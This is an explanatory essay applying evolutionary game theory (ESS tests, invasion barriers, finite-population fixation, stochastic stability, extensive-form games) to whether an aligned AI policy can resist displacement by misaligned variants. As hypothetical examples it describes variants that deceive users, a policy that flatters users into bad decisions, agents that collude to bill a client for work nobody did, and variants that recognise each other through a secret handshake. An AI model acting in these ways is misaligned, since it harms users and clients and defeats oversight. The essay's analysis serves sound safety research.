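# Can evolutionary stability certify that a trained AI policy will not be replaced by a misaligned variant?

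## The invasion test and the guarantee asked of it

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace by natural selection once nearly everyone in a population has adopted it. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which uses mathematics to study populations where the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Biologists devised it to explain animal fights, economists and philosophers borrowed it to study customs and conventions, and some researchers now apply it to AI. A proof that a well-behaved AI system's way of acting is evolutionarily stable might show that competition and repeated retraining will not replace it with a harmful one.

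Natural selection applies fairly literally to AI systems. According to Lo and Zhao (2026), *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, models multiply through deployment and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common, even if no system wants to be copied. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) asks for something close to a guarantee. If AI agents came to make most decisions about resources, and their preferences could evolve, which preferences would ensure that they kept taking care of people? Chassang uses evolutionary stability to look for an answer. Both works assume that helping people uses resources an AI system could have put into its own expansion, so selection works against alignment unless something else counteracts it.

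### Populations, policies and payoffs

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses what to do in each situation; game theorists call it a strategy. The population is the set of systems competing to be copied, and a policy's fitness is whatever determines how many copies or successors it gets in the next round. Nearly all members start with the same policy, the incumbent. An invader is a different policy that appears in a small share of the population. A misaligned variant is an invader whose behaviour harms the people its developers meant the incumbent to serve, regardless of its fitness.

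A policy's fitness depends on which other policies it meets. For example, a negotiating agent that always splits the difference may do well among others like it but badly among hard bargainers. The standard model therefore has members of the population meet in pairs and writes u(X,Y) for the payoff to a system running X when it meets one running Y. For humans, it is hard to put money, injury and death on a single scale of payoff. For animals, Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, could use contribution to reproductive success as the scale, and he called that equivalence the main justification for applying game theory to them. For AI systems, the corresponding scale is the number of copies.

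### Two forms of one test

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to know why male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted answer was that deadly fighting would be bad for the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), they thought selection between groups was too weak to explain this in most cases, and looked for a fighting strategy that would persist when selection acts on individuals. Under their rough definition, if most of the population uses such a strategy, no mutant strategy would give higher fitness.

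The precise version with a small invading group is due to Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Let a share ε of the population run an invader B while the rest run the incumbent A, and let everyone meet at random. On average,

A earns (1 − ε)·u(A,A) + ε·u(A,B)

B earns (1 − ε)·u(B,A) + ε·u(B,B)

A strategy A is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy B, A earns strictly more than B whenever B's share of the population, ε, is small enough. The invasion barrier is the share below which this holds.

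Maynard Smith and Price had given a test with no ε in it. A is an ESS if, for every B, one of these holds:

- u(A,A) > u(B,A); or
- u(A,A) = u(B,A) and u(A,B) > u(B,B).

*A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer et al., 1979) shows in one line why the two forms agree, by subtracting B's earnings from A's. The difference is (1 − ε)G + εH, where G = u(A,A) − u(B,A) is the incumbent's edge in meetings with incumbents and H = u(A,B) − u(B,B) is its edge in meetings with invaders. If G is positive, A earns more than B for small enough ε, however negative H is. If G is negative, a rare B wins. If G is zero, the sign of H decides. A rare invader meets almost only incumbents, so its meetings with other invaders matter only when G is zero.

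The tie-break is easy to overlook, and Maynard Smith and Price did so in the founding paper. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles. "Retaliator" fights by convention and escalates only in reply, while "Mouse" never escalates and runs from anyone who does. No contest involving only these two styles escalates, so all four average payoffs were 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price list Retaliator as an ESS and remark that Mouse does equally well. By the tie-break that appears later in the same article, Retaliator narrowly fails to qualify, since u(A,B) and u(B,B) are both 29.0. Mouse is a neutral invader, which selection neither removes nor spreads. However, they calculated that once Mouse exceeds 7 percent of the population, Retaliator will lose its place as the main type to a more aggressive style that starts occasional fights and keeps escalating against opponents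 that don't fight back.

### Nash equilibrium, and games with no stable strategy

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. When everyone plays the same policy A, this means u(A,A) ≥ u(X,A) for every X. Every ESS meets this condition, but some policies that meet it are not ESSs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a simple example in which two players who both choose S1 get 2 each, and every other combination gives 1 each. Everyone playing S2 is a Nash equilibrium, but the first S1 player to appear loses nothing, and when two S1 players meet, they earn more than the S2 players.

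A strict Nash equilibrium, where every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, is always an ESS, but an ESS need not be strict. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource worth V, and an injury lowers an animal's payoff by C, which is greater than V. The stable strategy is to fight with probability V/C. Every alternative earns the same payoff against a population playing this strategy, so the equilibrium isn't strict. It is an ESS only because it meets the tie-break condition, which requires it to do better against each invader than the invader does against itself.

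Some games have no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, any fixed choice loses to the choice that beats it, so the only candidate is playing each with probability one third. If Rock invades, it earns 0 against this mixture, as the mixture does against itself, so the tie-break applies. The mixture must then earn strictly more against Rock than Rock earns against itself, but both earn 0. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, John Haigh shows that games with two basic strategies always have an ESS (except in the degenerate case where both always earn the same), while games with three may not. A simulated population playing one of the three-strategy games without an ESS cycled and never settled. In such a game, evolutionary stability could not certify any policy, aligned or misaligned.

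### A worked example

Take an incumbent A and a variant B with these payoffs.

| | Meeting A | Meeting B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | 4 | 1 |
| B earns | 3 | 5 |

A passes the test without the tie-break because 4 is more than 3. With a share ε of B in the population, A earns 4 − 3ε on average and B earns 3 + 2ε. The difference is 1 − 5ε, which is zero at ε = 0.2. A earns more than B when B is at 10 percent (3.7 against 3.2) and less when B is at 30 percent (3.1 against 3.6). So A is an ESS with an invasion barrier of 0.2.

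The two edges are G = 1 and H = −4. Whenever G is positive and H is negative, the barrier is G/(G − H), which here is 0.2. An invader that plays A some of the time and B the rest faces a higher barrier than B does, so 0.2 holds for every mixture of the two. Hofbauer et al. proved that in games of this kind, with finitely many basic strategies, every ESS has a single barrier that holds against all invaders.

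B is also an ESS, since against B, B earns 5 and A earns only 1. A would have to make up more than 80 percent of the population to take over from B. Maynard Smith had already noted that a game can have several ESSs, and that the starting mix then determines where a population ends up. An all-B population would earn 5 per meeting, compared with 4 for an all-A population, so a policy can be hard to displace without earning the most, even as measured by the policies' own payoffs.

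### What happens over time

The test compares earnings at one moment. A forecast needs a rule that turns earnings into copies, and Taylor and Jonker supplied the usual one, now known as the replicator dynamics. Let the number of systems running each policy grow at a rate equal to that policy's payoff, with every offspring running its parent's policy. A policy's share of the total then grows at its own rate minus the average rate:

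dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (payoff of policy i − average payoff)

where xᵢ is the share running policy i. Biological birth isn't essential. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, mention learning, copying and even infection as ways for a successful strategy to spread.

In the worked example, where x is B's share, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 1). The last factor is negative when x is below 0.2 and positive when x is above it, so B dies out if it starts below that barrier and takes over if it starts above. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this bistability. The same thing happens if selection works in separate rounds and each policy is copied in proportion to its payoff. If B starts at 10 percent, its share falls to 8.8, 7.5 and 6.4 percent over three rounds. If it starts at 30 percent, its share rises to 33, 38 and 44 percent.

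Taylor and Jonker proved that an ESS is stable under these dynamics, given a mild technical condition. A year later, Hofbauer et al. removed the condition and proved that every ESS is asymptotically stable, meaning that a population that starts near it stays near it and converges back to it. In their proof, they raise each basic strategy's share of the population to the power of that strategy's weight in the ESS and multiply the results. This product has a single peak, at the ESS. It rises when the ESS would earn more than the population's average and falls when the ESS would earn less. Near the ESS, the ESS would earn more, so the product rises and the population moves to the peak. In the worked example, the ESS is plain A and the product is just A's share, so the theorem gives the same result as the arithmetic.

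Two limits on the theorem matter for AI. First, its converse is false. Taylor and Jonker built a three-strategy game with an equilibrium that fails the ESS test, although the population spirals back to it after a disturbance, so failing the test does not prove that a policy will disappear. Second, the theorem can fail when generations are discrete, which is closer to how developers retrain and release models. In Taylor and Jonker's counterexample, a game similar to rock-paper-scissors, the population overshoots its mixed ESS each round and drifts outward. A policy like A avoids this problem because, according to Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the local stability of strict equilibria carries over to many kinds of dynamics, in both discrete and continuous time.

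### The guarantee as an argument

Suppose a developer has proved that an aligned policy A is an ESS of some game. To get from that theorem to a promise about deployed systems takes roughly these premises:

1. The game and its payoffs are right: they describe what the systems really do to one another.
2. Payoff in the game is what selection rewards.
3. The proof considered every variant that could arise.
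4. Invaders are rare (below the barrier) and come one at a time.
5. The population is large, and its members meet at random.
6. Copies are faithful: a successor of A runs A.

Conclusion: selection will not replace A with a misaligned variant.

Grant all six and the conclusion follows. It doesn't even depend on the replicator equation in particular. With one incumbent and one invader, Cressman and Apaloo observe, any process will do in which the better-earning policy gains share. The weight rests on the premises, and the worked example gives some feel for how much each one carries. (Whether real AI systems meet them is an empirical matter for later.)

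The proof that A is an ESS depends only on 4 exceeding 3, not on u(B,B), the payoff when two Bs meet. If u(B,B) were 50 instead of 5, A would still be an ESS, but the barrier would drop from 20 percent to 2 percent. This is also the payoff that developers are least able to measure in advance, since Bs seldom meet while B is rare. A certificate that reports "ESS" without a barrier could therefore mean very little. The example is also far simpler than most real interactions, which unfold over many moves with each side holding private information. The test itself is harder to pass in those settings.

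If selection doesn't follow the game's payoffs, the barrier can disappear. Suppose B costs less to run, and operators copy it as though its payoff in every meeting were 1.5 higher. Its effective payoff against A is then 4.5, above A's 4, and B spreads from any starting share. The theorem is still true of the original game, but it doesn't apply here because operators aren't selecting on that game's payoffs alone.

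"Every variant" in the definition means every strategy in the game as specified. Ganzfried (2025), in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games*, states the condition over all mixed strategies, which include every mix of A and B. The condition doesn't cover a third policy C that earns 4.1 against A but was left out of the payoff table. Maynard Smith and Price checked Retaliator against only four rivals, but a trained neural network can represent vastly more than five policies.

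The assumption that an invader starts out rare seems safest in biology, where a mutation begins in one animal. But a company can move a quarter of its customers to a new model overnight, which in the example is enough to put B past the barrier. Cases where invaders arrive together or keep arriving, or where the population is small enough for chance to matter, require separate theory.

Random meeting protects A because rare Bs seldom meet each other. If Bs can find each other, so that a fraction r of a B's meetings are with other Bs however few there are, a rare B earns 3 + 2r. This exceeds A's 4 once r passes one half. Agents would meet this way if they recognised their own kind or if one customer ran many of them.

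Cressman and Apaloo, following Maynard Smith, call the assumption of faithful copying "like begets like". Retraining can violate it without any competition. In the round-by-round version of the example, if 1.4 percent of A's successors come out as B each round, that is enough to carry B over the barrier, even though A earns more than B until B reaches it.

The definition of an ESS compares the payoffs that policies earn from one another. Neither it nor the six premises involves effects on people, so even a sound guarantee would cover only persistence. Lo and Zhao distinguish whether alignment persists from whether there is enough of it, and in their model selection can preserve some helpful behaviour indefinitely but too little for humans to survive. Either policy could also be the misaligned one. If A is a careful assistant and B is a variant that deceives its users, the barrier of 0.2 helps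 protect users. But if A flatters users into bad decisions and B is the corrected version its developers are trying to introduce, A is still an ESS with the same payoffs, and a correction that reaches only 15 percent of the population will die out.

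## Theory: several invaders, small populations and recurring mutation

The guarantee above assumes that invaders come one at a time, that the population is large, and that its members meet at random. Theorists have studied more realistic models that drop each of these assumptions. In the running example, A earns 4 against A and 1 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 5 against B. A is an ESS with a barrier of 20 percent, but it often loses its protection in the more realistic models.

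### Variants that recognise each other

Assortment means meeting one's own kind more often than by chance. It lets a rare B invade only if more than half of B's meetings are with other Bs, which is a lot of assortment for a rare variant. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how a variant could get the same benefit without assortment.

Suppose a variant H opens every meeting with a signal that A neither sends nor reacts to. H plays B if the other side returns the signal and plays A otherwise. H then earns 4 against A, as A does against itself, and 5 against another H. When H has a share ε of the population, A earns 4 and H earns 4 + ε, so H's share grows however small it is. Robson called the signal a "secret handshake". A is still an ESS of the game that contains only A and B, but that result doesn't cover H because the game has no policies that can signal.

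*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) simulated small populations playing a repeated cooperation game and found that selection can produce handshakes, in which a strategy uses its moves to recognise copies of itself.

Assortment can also protect an incumbent. A rare variant gains from meeting its own kind only if it earns more against itself than against A. A variant that exploits A but does badly against other exploiters would spread less easily if it met them more often.

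### Neutral variants as stepping stones

Two invaders can succeed together even if each would fail alone. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) describes an ESS that is not robust when two particular mutants appear together in equal shares. A policy like A, which does strictly better against itself than any rival does, is safer because nearly all meetings are still with A as long as the invaders are few in total. But the barrier can shrink as the number of different invaders grows. The same article proves that if a barrier holds against any two invaders, then that barrier divided by m holds against m invaders. A barrier of 10 percent against pairs therefore guarantees a barrier of only 2 percent against five invaders at once.

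Invaders that arrive one after another are harder to rule out. Suppose the example also includes a policy N that behaves like A towards A and towards other Ns, earning 4 each time. But N lacks A's defences against B, so when N and B meet, B earns 6 and N earns 0. N is a neutral invader, so its share can rise or fall by chance alone. If that share reaches n, a newly arrived B earns 3(1 − n) + 6n, or 3 + 3n, which exceeds the 4 that A earns once n passes one third. B then spreads, and once Bs make up more than a fifth of the As and Bs together, B earns more than A even without N.

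The economist Matthijs van Veelen calls this an indirect invasion. The best-studied case is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Within a round, a player always gets more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Julián García and van Veelen give each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In their simulations, each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another.

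Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, averages 3 per round against itself. An unconditional defector averages 1.75 against tit-for-tat, so it can't invade. But an unconditional cooperator also averages 3 in a tit-for-tat population, so its share can drift upward. Defectors average 4 against unconditional cooperators. With these payoffs, a rare defector does better than everyone else once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 56 percent of the population.

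According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if mutants can differ from one another. García and van Veelen later proved that when the game is likely enough to continue, every Nash equilibrium can be upset by a neutral mutant that, once it spreads, allows another strategy to invade. Such invasions can lead from defection to cooperation. For example, a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent is neutral among defectors, and once it is common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds can invade.

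García and van Veelen also simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, starting with every player defecting. They represented strategies as simple machines of unlimited size and gave each player a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not escape the cycle, because the theorem covers strategies of any sophistication.

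For games like this one, which have no ESS, van Veelen proposed a weaker test in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012). The test is stricter than neutral stability, which requires only that no rare mutant earns more than the incumbent. A neutrally stable strategy passes if none of its neutral mutants, or their neutral mutants in turn, allows a mutant with a real advantage to invade. Van Veelen proved that a strategy passes exactly when it belongs to a minimal "ES set", a group of strategies that is stable as a whole under the replicator dynamics. The population may drift within the group, but selection brings it back if it strays slightly outside. No strategy passes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with enough repetition, although strategies in other games can.

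If an aligned policy passes this test, the test protects only the set the policy belongs to. N could get the same payoff as A and still treat users worse, because payoffs between policies don't include effects on people. A developer would therefore have to show that every policy in the set is aligned.

Researchers disagree about how much neutral drift matters in practice. André (2023) argues in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem* that meetings between mutants produce only weak selection, because its strength is proportional to how common mutants are. He thinks it matters only when all other forces are very weak. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) found that mutation made cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions. The example above suggests one way this could happen. If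 Bs keep turning up and make up 2 percent of the population, A earns 0.02 more per meeting than N, because A gets 1 against B and N gets nothing. N is then no longer neutral, and selection slowly removes it, so regular attacks preserve a defence that could drift away if it were never used.

### Small populations and luck

In an infinite population, a rare invader that earns less than the incumbent always dies out. In a finite population, it can spread past the barrier by chance. The usual model is the Moran process. At each step, one member reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a member picked at random. The population size N stays constant, so without further mutation one type eventually takes over, which biologists call fixation.

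Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, set each member's fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 the game makes no difference, and at w = 1 it is all that matters. If fᵢ is the fitness of a B and gᵢ the fitness of an A when there are i Bs, a single B takes over with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ)

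where the sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1 and each product over i from 1 to k. A neutral invader's chance is 1/N, because every member is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. If ρ is higher than 1/N, selection favours the replacement of A by B. With the running payoffs, the formula gives these results.

| Population | Intensity of selection | Chance that one B takes over | Chance if B were neutral |
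|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.28% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.03% | 1% |

So A is protected in a population of 100 when selection is strong, but not in a population of 10. A is also unprotected when the game only slightly affects who gets copied, though B's advantage is then tiny.

Nowak and colleagues used this comparison to define an ESS for finite populations. The incumbent must meet two conditions: a single invader has lower fitness than the incumbents, and its chance of taking over is below 1/N. The ordinary ESS test covers only something like the first. In a large population under weak selection, they showed, the second condition comes down to simple arithmetic. B is favoured to replace A if

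u(B,B) + 2u(B,A) > u(A,B) + 2u(A,A)

In the example, 5 + 2×3 = 11 and 1 + 2×4 = 9, so selection favours B's takeover although A is an ESS. The inequality holds when B earns more than A in a population that is one-third B. When both policies are best replies to themselves, selection therefore favours B's takeover if B's barrier is below one third, a result known as the one-third law. The exact condition for smaller populations gives the same answer in this example at every size. In populations of five or more, a lone B has lower fitness than the As around it, yet weak selection still favours its takeover.

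Nowak and colleagues conclude that being an ordinary ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the finite-population definition in small populations, and is necessary but not sufficient in large ones. They give a game with two ordinary ESSs. Only the first meets that definition in populations of up to 12, both meet it from 13 to 52, and only the second meets it from 53 upwards.

A limit derived in the same paper gives the guarantee some support. If the payoffs and the intensity of selection stay fixed while the population grows, the chance that one invader replaces a strict Nash equilibrium falls to zero. In the example at full intensity, the chance is already below one in a trillion with 1,000 members. But for any given population size, a large enough u(B,B) can undo this protection. If A earned nothing against B and Bs earned enormous amounts from each other, a single B would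 take over with a probability of about 3/7, even in a very large population. Developers can hardly observe u(B,B) while B is rare.

According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret showed that the one-third law holds for a huge number of the random processes used in population genetics, though there are exceptions. One exception, population growth, is relevant to fast-growing AI deployments. In the simulations of growing populations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), stronger selection could raise an invader's chances even when its barrier was a third or more, contrary to the law.

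*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) studies variants that differ only slightly from the incumbent, in games where group members contribute to a shared benefit. For any finite population size, there is such a game in which selection opposes the invasion of these variants but favours their fixation, so no population size rules this out in every such game. Which trait wins can also depend on the exact process that turns fitness into copies. The paper gives conditions under which the infinite-population answer is right for every selection process if the population is large enough, but no rule of thumb for how large that is.

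The right value of N for AI systems isn't obvious. Millions of running copies may all change at once when a provider replaces one model. If so, the number of independent units could be closer to 10 than to a million.

### Mutation that never stops

So far each invader has had one attempt, but real variants keep appearing. At a 0.28 percent chance of success per attempt, a population of 100 would lose A after about 350 attempts on average. A theory from economics describes which states a population spends its time in when variation recurs.

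Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a finite population in which better-performing strategies expand but players can mutate in every period. Peyton Young developed a similar theory the same year. Both studied the limit as mutations become very rare. A state is stochastically stable if, in that limit, the population still spends a positive share of its time near that state.

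The method is to count the mutations, or mistakes, needed to leave each state. Suppose 100 systems all adopt whichever policy currently earns more after each round, except that each has a small probability p of picking the other policy by mistake. Leaving the all-A state takes about 20 simultaneous mistakes, enough to put B over its barrier, while leaving the all-B state takes about 80. The probabilities are roughly of order p²⁰ and p⁸⁰, so as p shrinks, moves from B to A become vastly rarer than moves from A to B. The population spends almost all its time at B because B's basin of attraction, the range of starting mixtures that lead to it, covers 80 percent of the possibilities.

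If two policies are each stable once established, the risk-dominant one is stochastically stable. This is the policy that does better against an opponent equally likely to play either. Here it is B, whose payoffs against the two policies total 3 + 5 = 8, while A's total 4 + 1 = 5. Risk dominance requires only that B's barrier be below one half, whereas the one-third law requires it to be below one third. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reports that in large populations the same comparison of totals determines which of two policies is more common over time in many selection processes, whatever the mutation rate and the intensity of selection.

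The risk-dominant policy isn't always the one that earns most when everyone adopts it. If u(B,B) were 3 instead of 5, an all-B population would earn less than an all-A population, but B would still be risk-dominant, by 6 to 5. Population structure can change which policy is favoured. Under weak selection, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal summarise this structure in a number σ, which multiplies the payoffs from meeting the same policy. In a large, randomly mixing population, σ is 1. On a large network where everyone has four neighbours, it is 5/3 under the updating rule they use. With u(B,B) at 3, B would still be favoured on that network, by 8 to 7.7. The two policies would tie at σ = 2, which corresponds to three neighbours each, and A would be favoured at higher σ.

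A result about the very long run may not matter on any practical timescale. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) discusses this known limit of the theory, which the economist Glenn Ellison had pointed out. In the example with 100 systems, if each has a 1 percent chance of a mistake per round, enough of them switch to B together about once in 10²¹ rounds. At 10 percent, this happens about once in 1,200 rounds. A developer would need to know the error rate before concluding anything from B's stochastic stability.

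James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that suitable mutation rates can make any of the stable states the long-run outcome. Suppose an A turns into a B with probability p⁵, while a B turns into an A with probability p. Leaving all-A now has a probability of order p¹⁰⁰, compared with p⁸⁰ for leaving all-B, so A becomes the stochastically stable state. This is partly good news for AI developers, who have some control over how often retraining goes wrong and in which direction. But cutting errors by a constant factor, however large, doesn't change the long-run outcome as p goes to zero.

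### A continuum of policies

The proof that every ESS has a single barrier against all invaders requires finitely many basic strategies. Neural networks have continuously adjustable parameters, so a policy may have infinitely many close variants. A family of variants could have B's payoffs, except that each earns 4 − g against A, where g can be any number above 0 and up to 1. Each variant loses to A when rare. The barrier against it is g/(g + 4), which is 20 percent for g = 1, 2.4 percent for g = 0.1 and 0.25 percent for g = 0.01. Because the barrier shrinks toward zero as g does, no positive barrier holds for the whole family. If a developer tested a thousand of these variants and reported the smallest barrier, an untested variant could still have a smaller one.

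When policies form a continuum, a population may also stay at a policy once it is there but fail to return after a small displacement. Cressman and Apaloo illustrate this with policies labelled by a number x, where x earns ax² + bxy against y. With a = −1 and b = 3, any variant x in a population at 0 earns −x², less than the incumbent's 0, so nothing can invade. If retraining moves the whole population to 0.1, members earn 0.020, while a variant at 0.12 earns 0.0216 and one at 0.08 earns 0.0176. Selection therefore favours variants further from 0, and the population moves away from the uninvadable policy.

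Biologists call a policy convergence stable if selection moves a nearby population towards it in small steps. In this family, 0 is uninvadable when a is negative and convergence stable when 2a + b is negative, and neither condition implies the other. If a = 1 and b = −3, selection moves the population to 0 in small steps, but variants on both sides of 0 can then invade, and the population may split into two types.

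A policy with both properties can still be hard to restore in one jump. With a = −2 and b = 3, a population at 0.1 has a payoff of 0.010. A variant at 0.08 has a payoff of 0.0112 and can spread, but the original policy at 0 has a payoff of 0 and can't. The population could therefore be corrected gradually, but not by reintroducing a few copies of the original policy.

André considers convergence a more important constraint on biological evolution than the ESS tie-break, because complex adaptations have to build up through small, individually useful changes. He notes that some strategies pass the ESS test but could never evolve this way. The argument applies only partly to AI, because a developer can install a policy that no series of small improvements would have produced. It still applies after that if retraining keeps making small changes.

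The outcome of such a process can depend heavily on its starting point. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* describes work by LaPorte and colleagues on strategies that remember one round of a repeated cooperation game. When cooperating lowered a player's payoff by a tenth of the benefit it gave, 28 percent of 6,561 starting points led to full cooperation, 21 percent to full defection, and the rest to other outcomes.

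### From stability to a forecast

Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, accept the mathematics of the ESS but argue that a common way of using it often misses important outcomes. In this approach, which they call the ESS methodology, researchers describe a situation as a game, find its ESSs, and treat those as the possible outcomes of evolution.

Huttegger and Zollman's main example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith introduced to study honest signalling. One animal is either needy or healthy and can send a signal that lowers its own chance of survival. A relative then decides whether to give up a resource. When the signal lowers survival enough, the game has an ESS in which only needy animals signal and the relative gives only in response. It also has equilibria in which nobody signals. These fail the ESS test, but a population that starts near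 them stays near them. When the animals' interests conflicted significantly, most starting populations in the simulations ended up in or near such states, and few reached the ESS. If the signal lowers survival too little for honest signalling to be stable, a partly honest mixture can persist instead. This mixture isn't an ESS either, yet more starting populations seem to reach it than reach honest signalling under similar conflict. Huttegger and Zollman expect similar failures in many games where players move in sequence, and recommend studying the dynamics and the sizes of the basins of attraction directly.

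The objection is weaker when the ESS test is used to certify a policy than when it is used to make a prediction. A biologist wants to know which state evolution will reach from an unknown start, whereas a developer deploys A almost everywhere and wants to know whether it will stay common. The ESS test suits the developer's question because it examines populations made up almost entirely of A. But two of Huttegger and Zollman's points still apply. An ESS may have a small basin of attraction, so A might survive only small disturbances. A misaligned policy that fails the test could also persist for a long time, so developers shouldn't expect selection to remove it.

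Evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) analysis is useful because it requires little information. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (2023), it needs only a set of possible traits, a measure of fitness and a stability condition, and the fitness measure can be much more general than survival. It doesn't require specifying exactly how success leads to copying, which is largely unknown for AI systems. Huttegger and Zollman grant that an ESS is stable under a broad class of dynamics and is usually much easier to find than a full description of the dynamics. A failed test often identifies the variant that would invade. The method works best as an early check on a policy, before an analysis of basins of attraction, population size and mutation.

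### When agents inherit a way of learning

All of these models assume that a policy's payoffs against each opponent are fixed. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, revised September 2025), He and Libgober instead let agents inherit a world model that limits what they can believe. Within those limits, each agent adopts the belief that best fits its data and plays what looks like the best response. Selection then favours world models whose users earn more in reality, whether or not their beliefs are true. A false world model can therefore invade a population of agents with a correct one. For example, it can make its users act as if their opponents' choices had no effect on the outcome, which can commit them to a profitable strategy.

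He and Libgober also identify an effect they call stability reversal. When model A is dominant, its users earn more than model B's users against each type of opponent. In an ordinary game with fixed payoffs, A would then do better at any population share, and B could never take over by selection. But when B is dominant, its users earn more on average, because they now learn mostly from meetings with each other, and the data from those meetings lead them to more profitable beliefs. Among AI agents that keep learning after deployment, a variant could therefore lose every kind of matchup in tests run while it is rare and still do better than the original once it is common.

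## Theory: sequential games with hidden information

So far, each meeting between two agents has been a single simultaneous choice with payoffs in a table. But AI agents that negotiate or share work send messages, respond to the ones they receive, and often don't know what the other agent has seen or done. A policy for such a game includes responses to situations that may never come up, and selection has little effect on those responses.

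### Games as trees

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree. Each branching point belongs to the player who moves there or to chance, which picks a branch with fixed probabilities. Each end point lists the players' payoffs. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) notes that trees can also represent simultaneous moves and information that only some players have. Both rely on information sets, which are groups of decision points that a player cannot tell apart and so must treat alike. For example, a poker player's decision points that differ only in the opponent's cards belong to one information set. Simultaneous moves are represented as moves made in turn, where the second player doesn't see what the first has done.

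A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each choice at each of a player's information sets. For an agent that may face 20 different yes-or-no questions, this takes only 20 numbers, although there are over a million complete plans that fix an answer to every question. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that behaviour strategies can reproduce any random mix of complete plans if players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did. Most of the theory assumes perfect recall, which an AI agent lacks if it loses the beginning of a long conversation.

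In this invented example, two AI agents share a job for a client. Each chooses either to work or to offer the other a collusive deal, such as billing the client for work that neither does. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. An agent that works and receives an offer can report it or accept it.

| Outcome | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 3 | 3 |
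| First offers, second reports | 0 | 3.5 |
| First offers, second accepts | 5 | 2 |
| Both offer | 0 | 0 |

Each agent has two information sets, one for its opening choice and one for its response if it works and an offer arrives. Agents with the incumbent policy, called reporters, work and would report an offer. Agents with a variant policy, called accepters, also work but would accept the offer, perhaps because retraining has made them too agreeable.

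### Selten's problem

The German economist Reinhard Selten extended evolutionary stability to games of this kind in *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* (1983). He first considered listing every complete plan in one payoff table and applying the usual test, but found this unsatisfactory, partly because some plans are duplicates. In the collusion game, an agent that makes an offer never gets to respond to one, so "offer, and report" and "offer, and accept" always lead to the same play. Neither can earn strictly more than the other, so neither can be an ESS.

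Selten therefore applied the test to behaviour strategies. A behaviour strategy that passes it against every other behaviour strategy is a direct ESS. Responses that nobody uses are still a problem. When everyone works, no offers arrive, so reporters and accepters both earn 3 in every meeting. The incumbent has no edge against either incumbents or invaders, so it fails the test.

Cressman (2018), in *Learning and Evolution in Games*, states that in general an ESS must reach every information set when it plays against itself, since otherwise a variant could change its response at an unreached one without lowering its payoff. This requirement is hard for an aligned policy to meet, because many of the responses that developers care about, such as refusing a bribe or reporting sabotage, concern situations that don't arise when every agent behaves well. A population of well-behaved agents can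 therefore fail to qualify as an ESS.

Reaching every information set isn't always enough. Cressman describes a game, due to the economist Eric van Damme, in which two players each choose L or R. They earn nothing if both choose L, and 1 each if one chooses L and the other R. If both choose R, they play a second round with these payoffs.

| | Against l | Against r |
|---|---|---|
| l earns | −5 | 5 |
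| r earns | −4 | 4 |

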